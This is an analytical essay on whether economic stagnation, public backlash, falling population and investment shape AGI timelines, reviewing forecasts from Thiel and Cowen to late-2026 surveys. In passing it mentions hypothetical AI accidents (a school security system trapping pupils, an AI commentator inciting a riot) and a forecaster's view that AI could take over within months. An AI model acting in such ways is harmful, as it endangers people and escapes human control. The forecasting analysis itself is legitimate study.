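The investor Peter Thiel and the economist Tyler Cowen both argued in 2011 that American progress had slowed around the early 1970s, but for different reasons. In his essay *The End of the Future*, Thiel blamed a loss of ambition and of belief in progress after the moon landing. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (Naudé, 2023) quotes his best-known complaint, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's length limit. Thiel saw computing as the main exception to the slowdown. He warned that politics would become a fight over fixed resources if growth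 did not return, but gave no date or rate.

Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* put more weight on easy gains that had run out. The United States once had plenty of free land, many bright children who had never been to school, and powerful inventions still to be put to use. By the 1970s it had used up most of these advantages. Cowen saw the internet as a partial exception to the stagnation, since he thought it gave people much enjoyment but produced little revenue and few jobs. He expected the stagnation to end eventually, but did not say when.

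The journalist Ross Douthat extended the argument to culture and politics in *The Decadent Society* (2020). According to Econlib's review, he defines decadence as a combination of economic stagnation, falling population, institutional decay and cultural exhaustion, and dates it from the end of the Apollo programme. He exempts the internet from the technological part of this decline but lists general AI, Mars travel and a cure for cancer among the things that never arrived. He forecasts that a decadent society can last a long time until a catastrophe or a renaissance ends it. The renaissance could come from a technological breakthrough, so the forecast is compatible with almost any outcome.

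The reviewer, economist Nikolai Wenzel, thinks Douthat exaggerates. He writes that people have complained of decline in every generation, and that technology has improved in less dramatic ways, for example by letting many people keep working through the pandemic.

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the Oxford economist and historian Carl Benedikt Frey blames stagnation on rigid institutions. *Freedom and the Future*, Gilder's (2026) review of the book, summarises his argument that centralised bureaucracies are good at catching up, because they can copy and scale known technology, while decentralised systems are better at exploring new directions. A country at the frontier needs exploration, but its established firms and officials tend to protect what they have. Frey thinks the United States has become more closed and that China, after decades of opening, has tightened control under Xi Jinping.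 He predicts a "productivity plateau" instead of runaway growth from AI.

Frey therefore doesn't exempt computing. He argues that AI handles chess more easily than a walk in the hills, and that it depends on people to explore the world. He also cites ARC, a set of puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks. Language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024, but their ARC scores stayed close to zero, with GPT-4o at about 5 percent.

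The most exact forecast is an older one by Huebner, whom Naudé quotes. In 2005 he calculated that innovation had peaked in 1873 and that humanity had reached 85 percent of the economic limit of technology. He predicted that it would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. Nobody can observe this limit, so nobody can check his forecast for 2018.

### Deep learning and AI in 2026

Thiel and Cowen wrote in 2011, a year before AlexNet, and exempted computing from their general argument. Without that exemption, the argument would have been badly wrong about AI, since the computing power used to train AI systems and the length of task they could complete both went on to grow exponentially. The exemption would also have been of some use in 2011, because it gave forecasters a reason not to expect the slowdown in transport or energy to spread to software. But they could not have predicted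 from it how fast neural networks were about to improve.

Douthat's judgment is harder to defend. Deep learning was already eight years old when he counted general AI among the disappointments, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the same year his book came out.

Frey's evidence about AI was out of date when his book appeared. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 percent on ARC. By late 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, which is hard to describe as repeating what people already know. Frey's prediction about productivity could still be right, because a country can have very capable AI but adopt it slowly.

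### The record on productivity

The stagnation writers' best defence is that life outside computing has changed slowly, and Naudé collects the evidence. Growth in Western Europe has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. By 2018, seven years after Thiel and Cowen wrote, British labour productivity was growing more slowly than at any time in 200 years. In Germany, total factor productivity grew by 2.73 percent a year in the 1960s but fell by 0.26 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. An index of American patents from 1840 to 2020 shows few breakthroughs outside the computer industry in its last three decades. A study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents found that new work had become less likely to change the direction of its field.

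These figures support the claim that the post-war boom ended and that computing did not bring it back, but they don't show that invention is running out. Naudé notes that Western European growth is now about as slow as it was in the 1870s and the 1900s. Those decades produced the telephone, the electric light bulb and the aeroplane, so inventions that later transform the economy can appear when growth is slow.

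A likely explanation is that innovations take decades to raise productivity. Silverberg and a colleague found almost no correlation between innovation and productivity growth in the same period, but innovation was a good predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later. The microprocessor fits this pattern, since it was introduced in 1971 and American productivity growth revived in the 1990s. If deep learning follows the same course from 2012, its main effect on productivity should come between about 2032 and 2042. A forecaster could then infer very little about how fast AI is improving from weak productivity growth in the 2020s.

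### Gilder's reply to Frey

George Gilder, a venture capitalist and writer, disputes Frey's measurements. He prefers time prices, which measure how long a typical worker must work to buy something. If a chair costs $40 when the hourly wage is $10, its time price is four hours. If the chair later costs $60 and the wage is $30, its time price has fallen to two hours. By this measure, Gilder argues, progress has been much faster and more widespread than Frey's statistics suggest. Frey points out that national income accounts leave out free services such as Wikipedia, but Gilder complains that Frey doesn't follow this up.

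He also thinks Frey trusts official figures on Soviet and Chinese growth too much, and so overrates what central planning achieved. He believes progress depends on the freedom of exceptional individuals, and that Frey's hope of balancing a strong bureaucracy with creative entrepreneurs is unrealistic.

Gilder is right that free services deserve more attention, but time prices don't rebut Frey's main claim. They can show that people are far better off than their ancestors even when progress is slowing. To refute a forecast of a plateau, Gilder would need to show that time prices in rich countries have recently been falling as fast as before, and he gives no such figures in his review. He doesn't challenge Frey's doubts about AI and appears to share them. He worries that population growth is collapsing, and he thinks Frey should have written about that instead of carbon dioxide.

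## AGI forecasts built on backlash, crisis and falling population

Writers on stagnation rarely say when they expect AGI. A few forecasters have included social conditions in their estimates of when it will arrive, partly because two funders offered prizes for AGI forecasts. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20 percent. It offered $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to lower that estimate below 3 percent. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy ran a contest on the chance of AGI by the same date. Trevor Klee entered the first contest, while Geoffrey Miller and the team of Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered the second. The economist Robin Hanson came to the subject separately, through falling birth rates.

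### Klee's accident

Klee objected that the Future Fund had justified its 20 percent estimate only with technical considerations, such as progress in hardware and algorithms. His own argument has five steps.

1. Before AGI, companies will build intermediate systems that take over particular jobs, including some management decisions.
2. One of these systems will cause a widely publicised accident or take part in a frightening military action.
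3. Public anger will push governments to regulate AI until a new model is as slow and expensive to develop as a new drug, or even a nuclear plant.
4. China will restrict AI too.
5. The restrictions will delay AGI by decades.

In step 4, Klee answers the objection that Western restraint would let China pull ahead. He thinks Chinese citizens might protest against AI, as they have against nuclear plants, but he expects officials to do more to restrain it. If Western governments began to worry that AI could rival their own power, he argues, the Chinese government would worry too, and it has often sacrificed growth to keep control. He cites its crackdown on technology companies and its COVID lockdowns. But a government that feared AI could also take it away from private companies and continue developing it in secret.

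Klee imagines four accidents. A politician uses AI to run fake websites and social media accounts, and perhaps wins an election. A school's security system will not lift a lockdown during a shooting, which traps the pupils. An AI commentator starts a deadly riot with a false story about a school. A drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine. Each leads to new rules, such as identity checks for users of large datasets or legal liability for what an AI writes.

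He concedes that none of these would end AI development. In the first case, he expects that only universities and big corporations could cope with the rules, and that their internal controls would keep them from building AGI soon. That delay is doubtful, because big corporations already build most of the leading systems, and such rules would mostly remove their smaller competitors.

Klee thinks the military could also slow AI by taking it over. Civilians would then find it as hard to work on AI as on artillery, and progress would be as slow as on the F-35 fighter, which he says has been in development for 60 years, though the programme began in the 1990s. But military demand can also speed up a technology. The price of computing began its long fall around 1944, during World War II.

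To lower the estimate from 20 percent to 2 percent, the backlash would have to prevent AGI in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise arrive by 2043. If each of steps 2 to 5 has an 80 percent chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, all four happen 41 percent of the time, and the chance of AGI falls only to about 12 percent. Each step would need a chance of about 97 percent to bring the estimate down to 2 percent.

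Klee gives no probabilities for the steps and writes that he doesn't understand how anyone could put an exact number on AGI by 2043, so his 2 percent is more a contest entry than a calculated estimate. His main historical evidence is also weak, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in large numbers four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

### Miller on moral stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that the date of AGI depends on how hard the problem is and on how much talent, money and hardware people devote to it. He says most forecasters focus on the difficulty and assume that the resources will keep growing. If the public came to regard AI as evil, the resources could shrink. He thinks such a backlash could slow AI more than strict regulation or a formal moratorium would.

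Miller expects unemployment to be one cause of such a backlash. Lawyers, journalists and engineers may lose their jobs before manual workers do, and they have the education and savings to organise a political movement. In 2023 he thought this would probably happen within 5 to 20 years. He also expects outrage over sexual uses of AI, such as fake pornography of real people, and over violence, such as attacks with hacked cars or drones.

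Stigma would then reduce the supply of researchers. Miller thinks AI researchers are especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration and could earn a good living in video games or cybersecurity instead. Investors would sell their shares, and companies such as Microsoft and Google might have to close or sell their AI laboratories to protect the rest of the business. Chip makers, banks and landlords might refuse to deal with people who work on AI. Strict laws and treaties would also become easier to adopt, as they did for chemical weapons after the First World War and for human cloning in the 1990s.

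Of the four forecasts, this one comes closest to the argument that cultural climate sets the pace of progress, because Miller explains how a change in attitudes would affect research. But some of his comparisons weaken his case. He notes that many investors already avoid weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, yet all of these remain large industries. He also names fields, such as behaviour genetics, whose researchers have kept working despite decades of hostility. Miller replies that those fields attract unusually thick-skinned people and AI does not. That may be true at first, but a lasting stigma would drive out the sensitive researchers and leave the thick-skinned ones.

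The timing is a bigger problem, because AI will cause the most unemployment when it can do most jobs, which is also when AGI is close. One reader of Miller's essay feared that people would realise too late that AI was about to take their jobs, with little time to organise before losing their bargaining power.

Miller thinks a backlash strong enough to slow AGI by 2043 is fairly likely, but he gives no probability and doesn't say how long the delay would last. Forecasters could still check parts of his argument by tracking whether researchers leave AI, investment funds exclude AI companies and suppliers refuse to work with them. Hostile opinion alone, such as Americans' opposition to local data centres, doesn't show that AI companies are short of staff or money.

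### Ten probabilities multiplied

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It lists ten conditions for reaching AGI by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Chance | Product so far |
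|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
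| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The forecast is 0.4 percent, but social and economic conditions explain little of why it is so low. The first five conditions, which concern technology and industry, have a combined chance of 1.1 percent. The other five, which require that there be no war, pandemic, depression, regulation or AI-caused delay, have a combined chance of 38 percent. Even if these five were certain to hold, the forecast would rise only to 1.1 percent.

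Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think regulation is much less dangerous to progress than Klee does. They give it a 30 percent chance of derailing AGI, while his forecast requires about 90 percent. They give a severe depression a 5 percent chance, which fits the American record of the 1930s, when industrial research kept growing through the Depression.

### Why long chains give low answers

Critics call this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. The AI Alignment Forum entry *multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each, which multiplies out to about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two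 would have left him with a 25 percent chance overall, but prediction markets implied 75 percent, and he won the nomination.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, advises against using the method at all. His main point, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that each stage's probability has to assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. For example, once Trump had won several primaries, he was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August.

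A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AGI needs five steps, and all of them depend on whether AI research is going well, which has a 50 percent chance. Each step has a 90 percent chance if research is going well and a 10 percent chance if it is going badly. Each step therefore has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives about 3 percent. The true chance is about 30 percent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

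Small underestimates also compound. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95 percent, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who cautiously puts each step at 85 percent will estimate the chance of all ten at about 20 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and accept that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces low odds. They reply that their numbers already assume a world on its way to AGI, where companies build chip factories much faster than they do today and the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics are higher. Multiplying is correct if the probabilities really are conditional, and the evidence that long chains usually give answers that are too low is mostly anecdotes like Silver's.

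But some of their numbers look too low. One critic pointed out that the war estimate depends heavily on a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production had grown massively, Taiwan would probably matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they might have set the risk too high, but raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70 to 90 percent raises their final estimate only to 0.5 percent.

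The 16 percent for running costs matters more. Another critic argued that, judging by existing AI, it relies on a far too high estimate of the computation needed to imitate a brain. By that estimate, the critic added, GPT-3 should have performed like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Changing the 16 percent to 80 percent would by itself raise the forecast to 2 percent.

A more basic problem is that the list includes only events that would slow AI down. The critic who raised Taiwan proposed adding three that could speed it up: an international race, an economic boom that brings a lot of money into AI, and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on course for AGI by 2043, the forecast would be about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it would still be about 3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said including such events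 was very reasonable.

The same criticism applies to Klee and Miller. Fear might lead to restrictions after an accident, but it might also lead to a large government programme after a foreign advance, as it did in the 1980s in response to Japan's plans for AI. Forecasters who consider the social climate have to allow for both slower and faster progress.

### Hanson's formula for a shrinking economy

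In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson forecasts a pause in innovation caused by falling population, not by an accident or political movement. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Because birth rates are falling, he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would "grind to a halt" until birth rates recovered, perhaps centuries later.

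To estimate how much innovation remains, he simplifies the future into exponential growth followed by an abrupt switch to exponential decline. The economy doubles every *D* years before the switch and halves every *H* years after it. If output at the switch is 1 unit a year, total output over the whole decline is

total during the decline = *H* / ln 2

This is finite, although the decline never ends. An economy that had kept growing instead would produce, in its next *T* years,

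total during growth = (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

Setting the two totals equal gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, and therefore

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

*T* is the total innovation of the declining centuries, expressed in years of normal growth. Hanson sets *D* at 23.9 years, close to the world economy's average since 1980. He uses population as a guide for *H*. If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves every two generations, or 60 years.

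1. *H*/*D* is 60/23.9 = 2.51.
2. The logarithm of 3.51 to base 2 is 1.81.
3. *T* is 23.9 × 1.81 = 43.3 years.
4. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73.3 years' worth of innovation.

The table shows how the answer changes with *H*.

| Halving time *H* | Children per woman | Innovation after the peak | Total, including 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 |
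| 60 years | 1.48 | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 |
| 120 years | 1.77 | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 |

Hanson gives 1.68 children for the last row, but there he assumes that two children per woman keep a population stable, while for his other two figures he assumes 2.1. With 2.1 throughout, the last figure should be 1.77.

The answer depends little on how fast the population falls. Doubling *H* always adds less than *D*, or 24 years, because the economy is already small by the time a slower decline makes much difference. By contrast, each year that the peak is delayed adds a full year.

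The weakest part of Hanson's argument is the assumption that innovation depends only on the size of the economy. He defends it by noting that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. But some of his readers think better institutions could produce more innovation from far fewer people. One says the Black Death killed half of Europe's population and was followed by the Renaissance. That episode is a reason not to treat the relationship between economic size and innovation as a law, though one episode can't refute the general relationship.

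Hanson's formula sets a deadline for AGI but doesn't predict when it will arrive. If AGI needs 50 more years of innovation at the usual rate, people will probably develop it, but it will take them longer than 50 years. If it needs 100, they won't develop it until the population recovers. Hanson thought reaching human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge".

### Jones's model and artificial researchers

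The economist Charles Jones, one of the four authors of the study on ideas becoming harder to find, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that birth rates in rich countries are already too low to keep their populations stable. The average was about 1.7 children per woman in the figures he uses, and only 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In his model,

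growth rate of knowledge = *α* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for people duplicating each other's work. A positive *β* means that each advance makes the next one harder. If *N* shrinks at a steady rate, growth in knowledge fades towards zero and income per person approaches a ceiling. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

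Suppose income per person is growing by 1 percent a year when the population begins to fall by 1 percent a year. If ideas don't become harder to find (*β* = 0), income eventually levels off 170 percent above where it started. With realistic values of *β*, it levels off only 60 to 90 percent higher.

These gains equal about 47 to 64 years of growth at 1 percent. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year halves in 69 years, and with that halving time Hanson's formula gives about 47 years of innovation after the peak. The two models give similar results, but this is weak confirmation because both assume that ideas come from people.

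Jones adds that waiting could make the decline permanent. In his model, a society that adopts the best possible birth policy early returns to lasting growth. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet, because more people would contribute too little new knowledge.

He writes that his results "are not a forecast", and both he and Hanson accept that AI could replace the missing researchers. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, describes models in which machines take over research completely. If new ideas don't become too hard to find, growth can then accelerate without limit, because people can keep building more machines. But if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit overall progress. For example,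 if AI designs a thousand new drugs a day but doctors have to run the trials, progress in medicine will depend on the number of doctors.

AI can make up for a shrinking population long before it reaches that extreme. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, AI only has to raise each researcher's output by about 1 percent a year to keep total research effort steady. It would have to do more to keep growth steady, because ideas become harder to find. But AI would have about thirty years to improve before Hanson's decline began.

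### Forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026, leading forecasters disagreed widely about AGI, but even the cautious ones gave it much higher odds than Klee or Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

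Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates gives roughly a 27 percent chance of AGI by 2043. This is higher than the 20 percent that Klee wanted to reduce, but the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI much sooner. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

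| Forecast | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klee | 2022 | AGI | 2% by 2043 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI that does nearly all work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | about 27% by 2043 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

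The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in response to technical evidence. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Even under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large speedup from AI by November was less than 4 percent.

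The November forecast depends heavily on that one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though he notes that many sceptics remain.

The experts' median of 2050 looks too late. The survey ended months before METR's estimate, and the panel's near-term forecasts were already too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model while the survey was still open.

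### If AGI is a few years away

Falling population would then not affect when AGI arrives. Hanson's formula assumes normal innovation for the next thirty years, and Jones's ceiling would take even longer to have an effect. Their work would matter for AGI forecasts only if AI stopped improving for decades.

Most of the shocks on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' list also matter less, because there is less time for them to happen. Their five risks have a combined chance of 62 percent over about 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, the combined chance over two years would be about 9 percent. The chance of derailment by war would fall from 30 percent to 3.5 percent, and by depression from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Regulation is the likely exception, since governments have more reason to act as AI becomes more capable.

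The stigma Miller described would probably come too late to slow work on AGI. He expected mass unemployment to provoke a backlash between 2028 and 2043, and people would need time to abandon careers and investments in AI. Public anger could still have an effect sooner if it gave politicians a reason to act.

Most of Klee's argument still holds, though not his number or his delay of decades. Lifland and colleagues assume that there will be no "substantial deliberate slowdown", though they urge companies and governments to begin one. Their forecast therefore leaves out the kind of event that Klee predicts. If there is a 50 percent chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028 without intervention, and a 30 percent chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35 percent.

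Few forecasters have published estimates of that second number, but the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect relevant predictions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

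## Public mood, investment and AI progress since 2022

In June 2022 the University of Michigan's index of American consumer sentiment fell to 50, the lowest since its surveys began in the early 1950s. That record stood until 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Gallup (2025) found that only 13 percent of Americans were satisfied that month with the way things were going in the country. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI improved rapidly in the years that followed.

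AI progress did not slow after the gloom. One case is weak evidence, but public mood has changed sharply several times since, and those changes can now be compared with figures for investment and AI capability.

### Three series side by side

The table covers the United States. Capital spending is what companies pay for long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. The last column gives a leading model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty tests.

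| Year | Consumer sentiment, November | Satisfied with the country, November | More concerned than excited about AI | Capital spending by big cloud companies | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 22% | 38% | $158 billion | not given |
| 2023 | 61 | 19% | 52% | not given | 122 (March) |
| 2024 | 72 | 22% | 51% | about $250 billion | 143 (December) |
| 2025 | 51 | 34% (February) | 50% | $411 billion | 147 (April) |
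| 2026 | 52 | 18% | 52% | $720–740 billion (forecast) | 174 |

The spending figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which covers only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Because the two sources count different companies, only the rough size of the increase is reliable.

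Consumer sentiment recovered until late 2024 and then collapsed. The Fiscal Times' *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar* (2026) reports a record low of 44.8 in May 2026, after disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised fuel prices. The average over the previous twenty years was 78.

The Chicago Fed economists estimate that the index has read 25 to 30 points too low since the survey moved to the web. If so, the true figure for November 2026 is about 77 to 82, which is normal. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) uses a different correction and still finds sentiment fairly low, even after a rise to 55.7 in December. Whether Americans appear gloomy therefore depends on which of these two reasonable corrections is used.

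Answers to Gallup's question about satisfaction with the country depend heavily on politics. Satisfaction rose from 20 percent in January 2025 to 34 percent in February, after Donald Trump returned to office. Brenan (2026) reports in *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* that it fell after the November 2026 midterm elections. EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026) puts the drop among Republicans at 16 percentage points in one month. Democrats and independents became more hopeful about the economy over the same weeks, according to Econbrowser.

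Other measures of mood give conflicting results for 2025. Smith, Cooperman and Deane write that satisfaction with the country's direction was higher in 2025 than in much of the period from 2020 to 2024. But Mediaite's *Gallup Poll* reports that 59.2 percent of Americans expected to have a high-quality life in five years, the lowest share in the two decades that Gallup has asked. A forecaster using national mood would first have to decide which measure to rely on.

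Americans' concern about AI itself rose in the months after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, two weeks after the release. The share had reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The most likely explanation is reverse causation, in which people encountered a capable AI system and then began to worry about it. However, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

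### Whether mood or money moved with capability

AI capability kept rising whether the national mood improved or worsened. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The leading score has now reached 174, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Progress did not visibly slow when consumer sentiment dropped during 2025.

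Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR (2026) re-estimated them with a revised set of tasks and found that they had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days since 2023. METR also warned that the set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, so estimates for the most capable models have become less certain.

Investment rose as AI became more capable. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that capital spending by five large companies has grown 70 percent a year since March 2023. If that continued, they would spend $770 billion in 2026, although company statements at the time pointed to less. The trend was the more accurate guide, since the four companies that Fitzgerald tracks now expect to spend $720 to $740 billion, not counting Oracle, the fifth company in Epoch AI's total.

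These companies paid little attention to consumers' gloom. They raised their combined investment plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July, and consumer sentiment hit its record low between those dates.

It is harder to show that the money came before the progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, before the spending boom, and the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was a major cause of that boom. The faster progress after April 2024 came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that these have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for other models. Spending growth did not jump similarly in 2024, which suggests that a new method caused much of the speedup.

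Companies needed the new data centres to train and run AI models, so investment probably drives AI progress as well as responding to it. Both have risen steadily, which makes it hard to tell how much each affects the other. Seeing whether progress slowed after a sharp fall in AI investment would be much more informative, but there has been no such fall since 2022.

### China

The Chinese public is far more positive about AI than the American public. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, but this can't easily explain a 44-point gap.

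China lags behind the United States in AI computing capacity although its public is more enthusiastic about AI, which suggests that public enthusiasm does not set the pace of progress. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, its best chips use more energy for the same work, and American export rules have limited what Chinese companies can buy.

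At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. CIO Dive reports that the United States has 55 percent of the capacity in the largest cloud companies' data centres, up from 52 percent three years earlier. Both shares grew while about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

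The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the difference in computing capacity would suggest. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models, and catching up is usually cheaper than leading. These are simpler explanations for the small gap than Chinese optimism. Optimism may matter more for how quickly people start using AI than for how fast the most capable systems improve.

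### Cuts to federal science funding

The American government reduced its support for science during the same period. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Science Foundation and proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion.

These cuts hardly affected frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Private companies develop those systems with private money, and the administration's proposal spared AI research. At their rate in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend as much on capital projects in four days as the NSF spends in a year. In the 1970s, by contrast, a decision by one defence agency could remove much of the field's funding.

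Frontier companies recruit people trained at universities, often on federal grants. A lasting cut to those grants could therefore reduce the number of AI researchers, but a student who gives up on a doctorate in 2026 would not have joined a company until about 2030. The effect is close to zero for forecasts that put AGI before then, but it would matter more for a forecast of 2050.

### How spending enters AI progress

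Effective training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculation, effective compute doubles even though the hardware is unchanged. Its growth is roughly a product of three yearly factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

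Suppose the factors are 2.5, 1.4 and 3.

1. Their product is 10.5, so effective compute grows 10.5 times a year.
2. A thousandfold gain takes ln 1000 / ln 10.5 = 2.9 years.
3. If spending stays flat, its factor is 1 and the product falls to 4.2.
4. The same gain then takes ln 1000 / ln 4.2 = 4.8 years.

Flat spending delays the gain by about two years. It doesn't stop progress, because the other two factors continue.

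Real estimates are similar. The cost of a given level of AI chip performance has been falling by about 30 percent a year, so the hardware factor is 1/0.7, or 1.43. For algorithms, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year.

The growth rate of spending depends on whose spending one counts. Capital spending by the big cloud companies grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, but spending on the largest training runs has grown faster. Globaia gives fivefold annual growth in compute, and dividing by 1.43 leaves a spending factor of 3.5.

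| Spending factor | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (largest training runs) | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.7 (all capital spending) | 7.3 times | 3.5 years |
| 1 (flat) | 4.3 times | 4.7 years |

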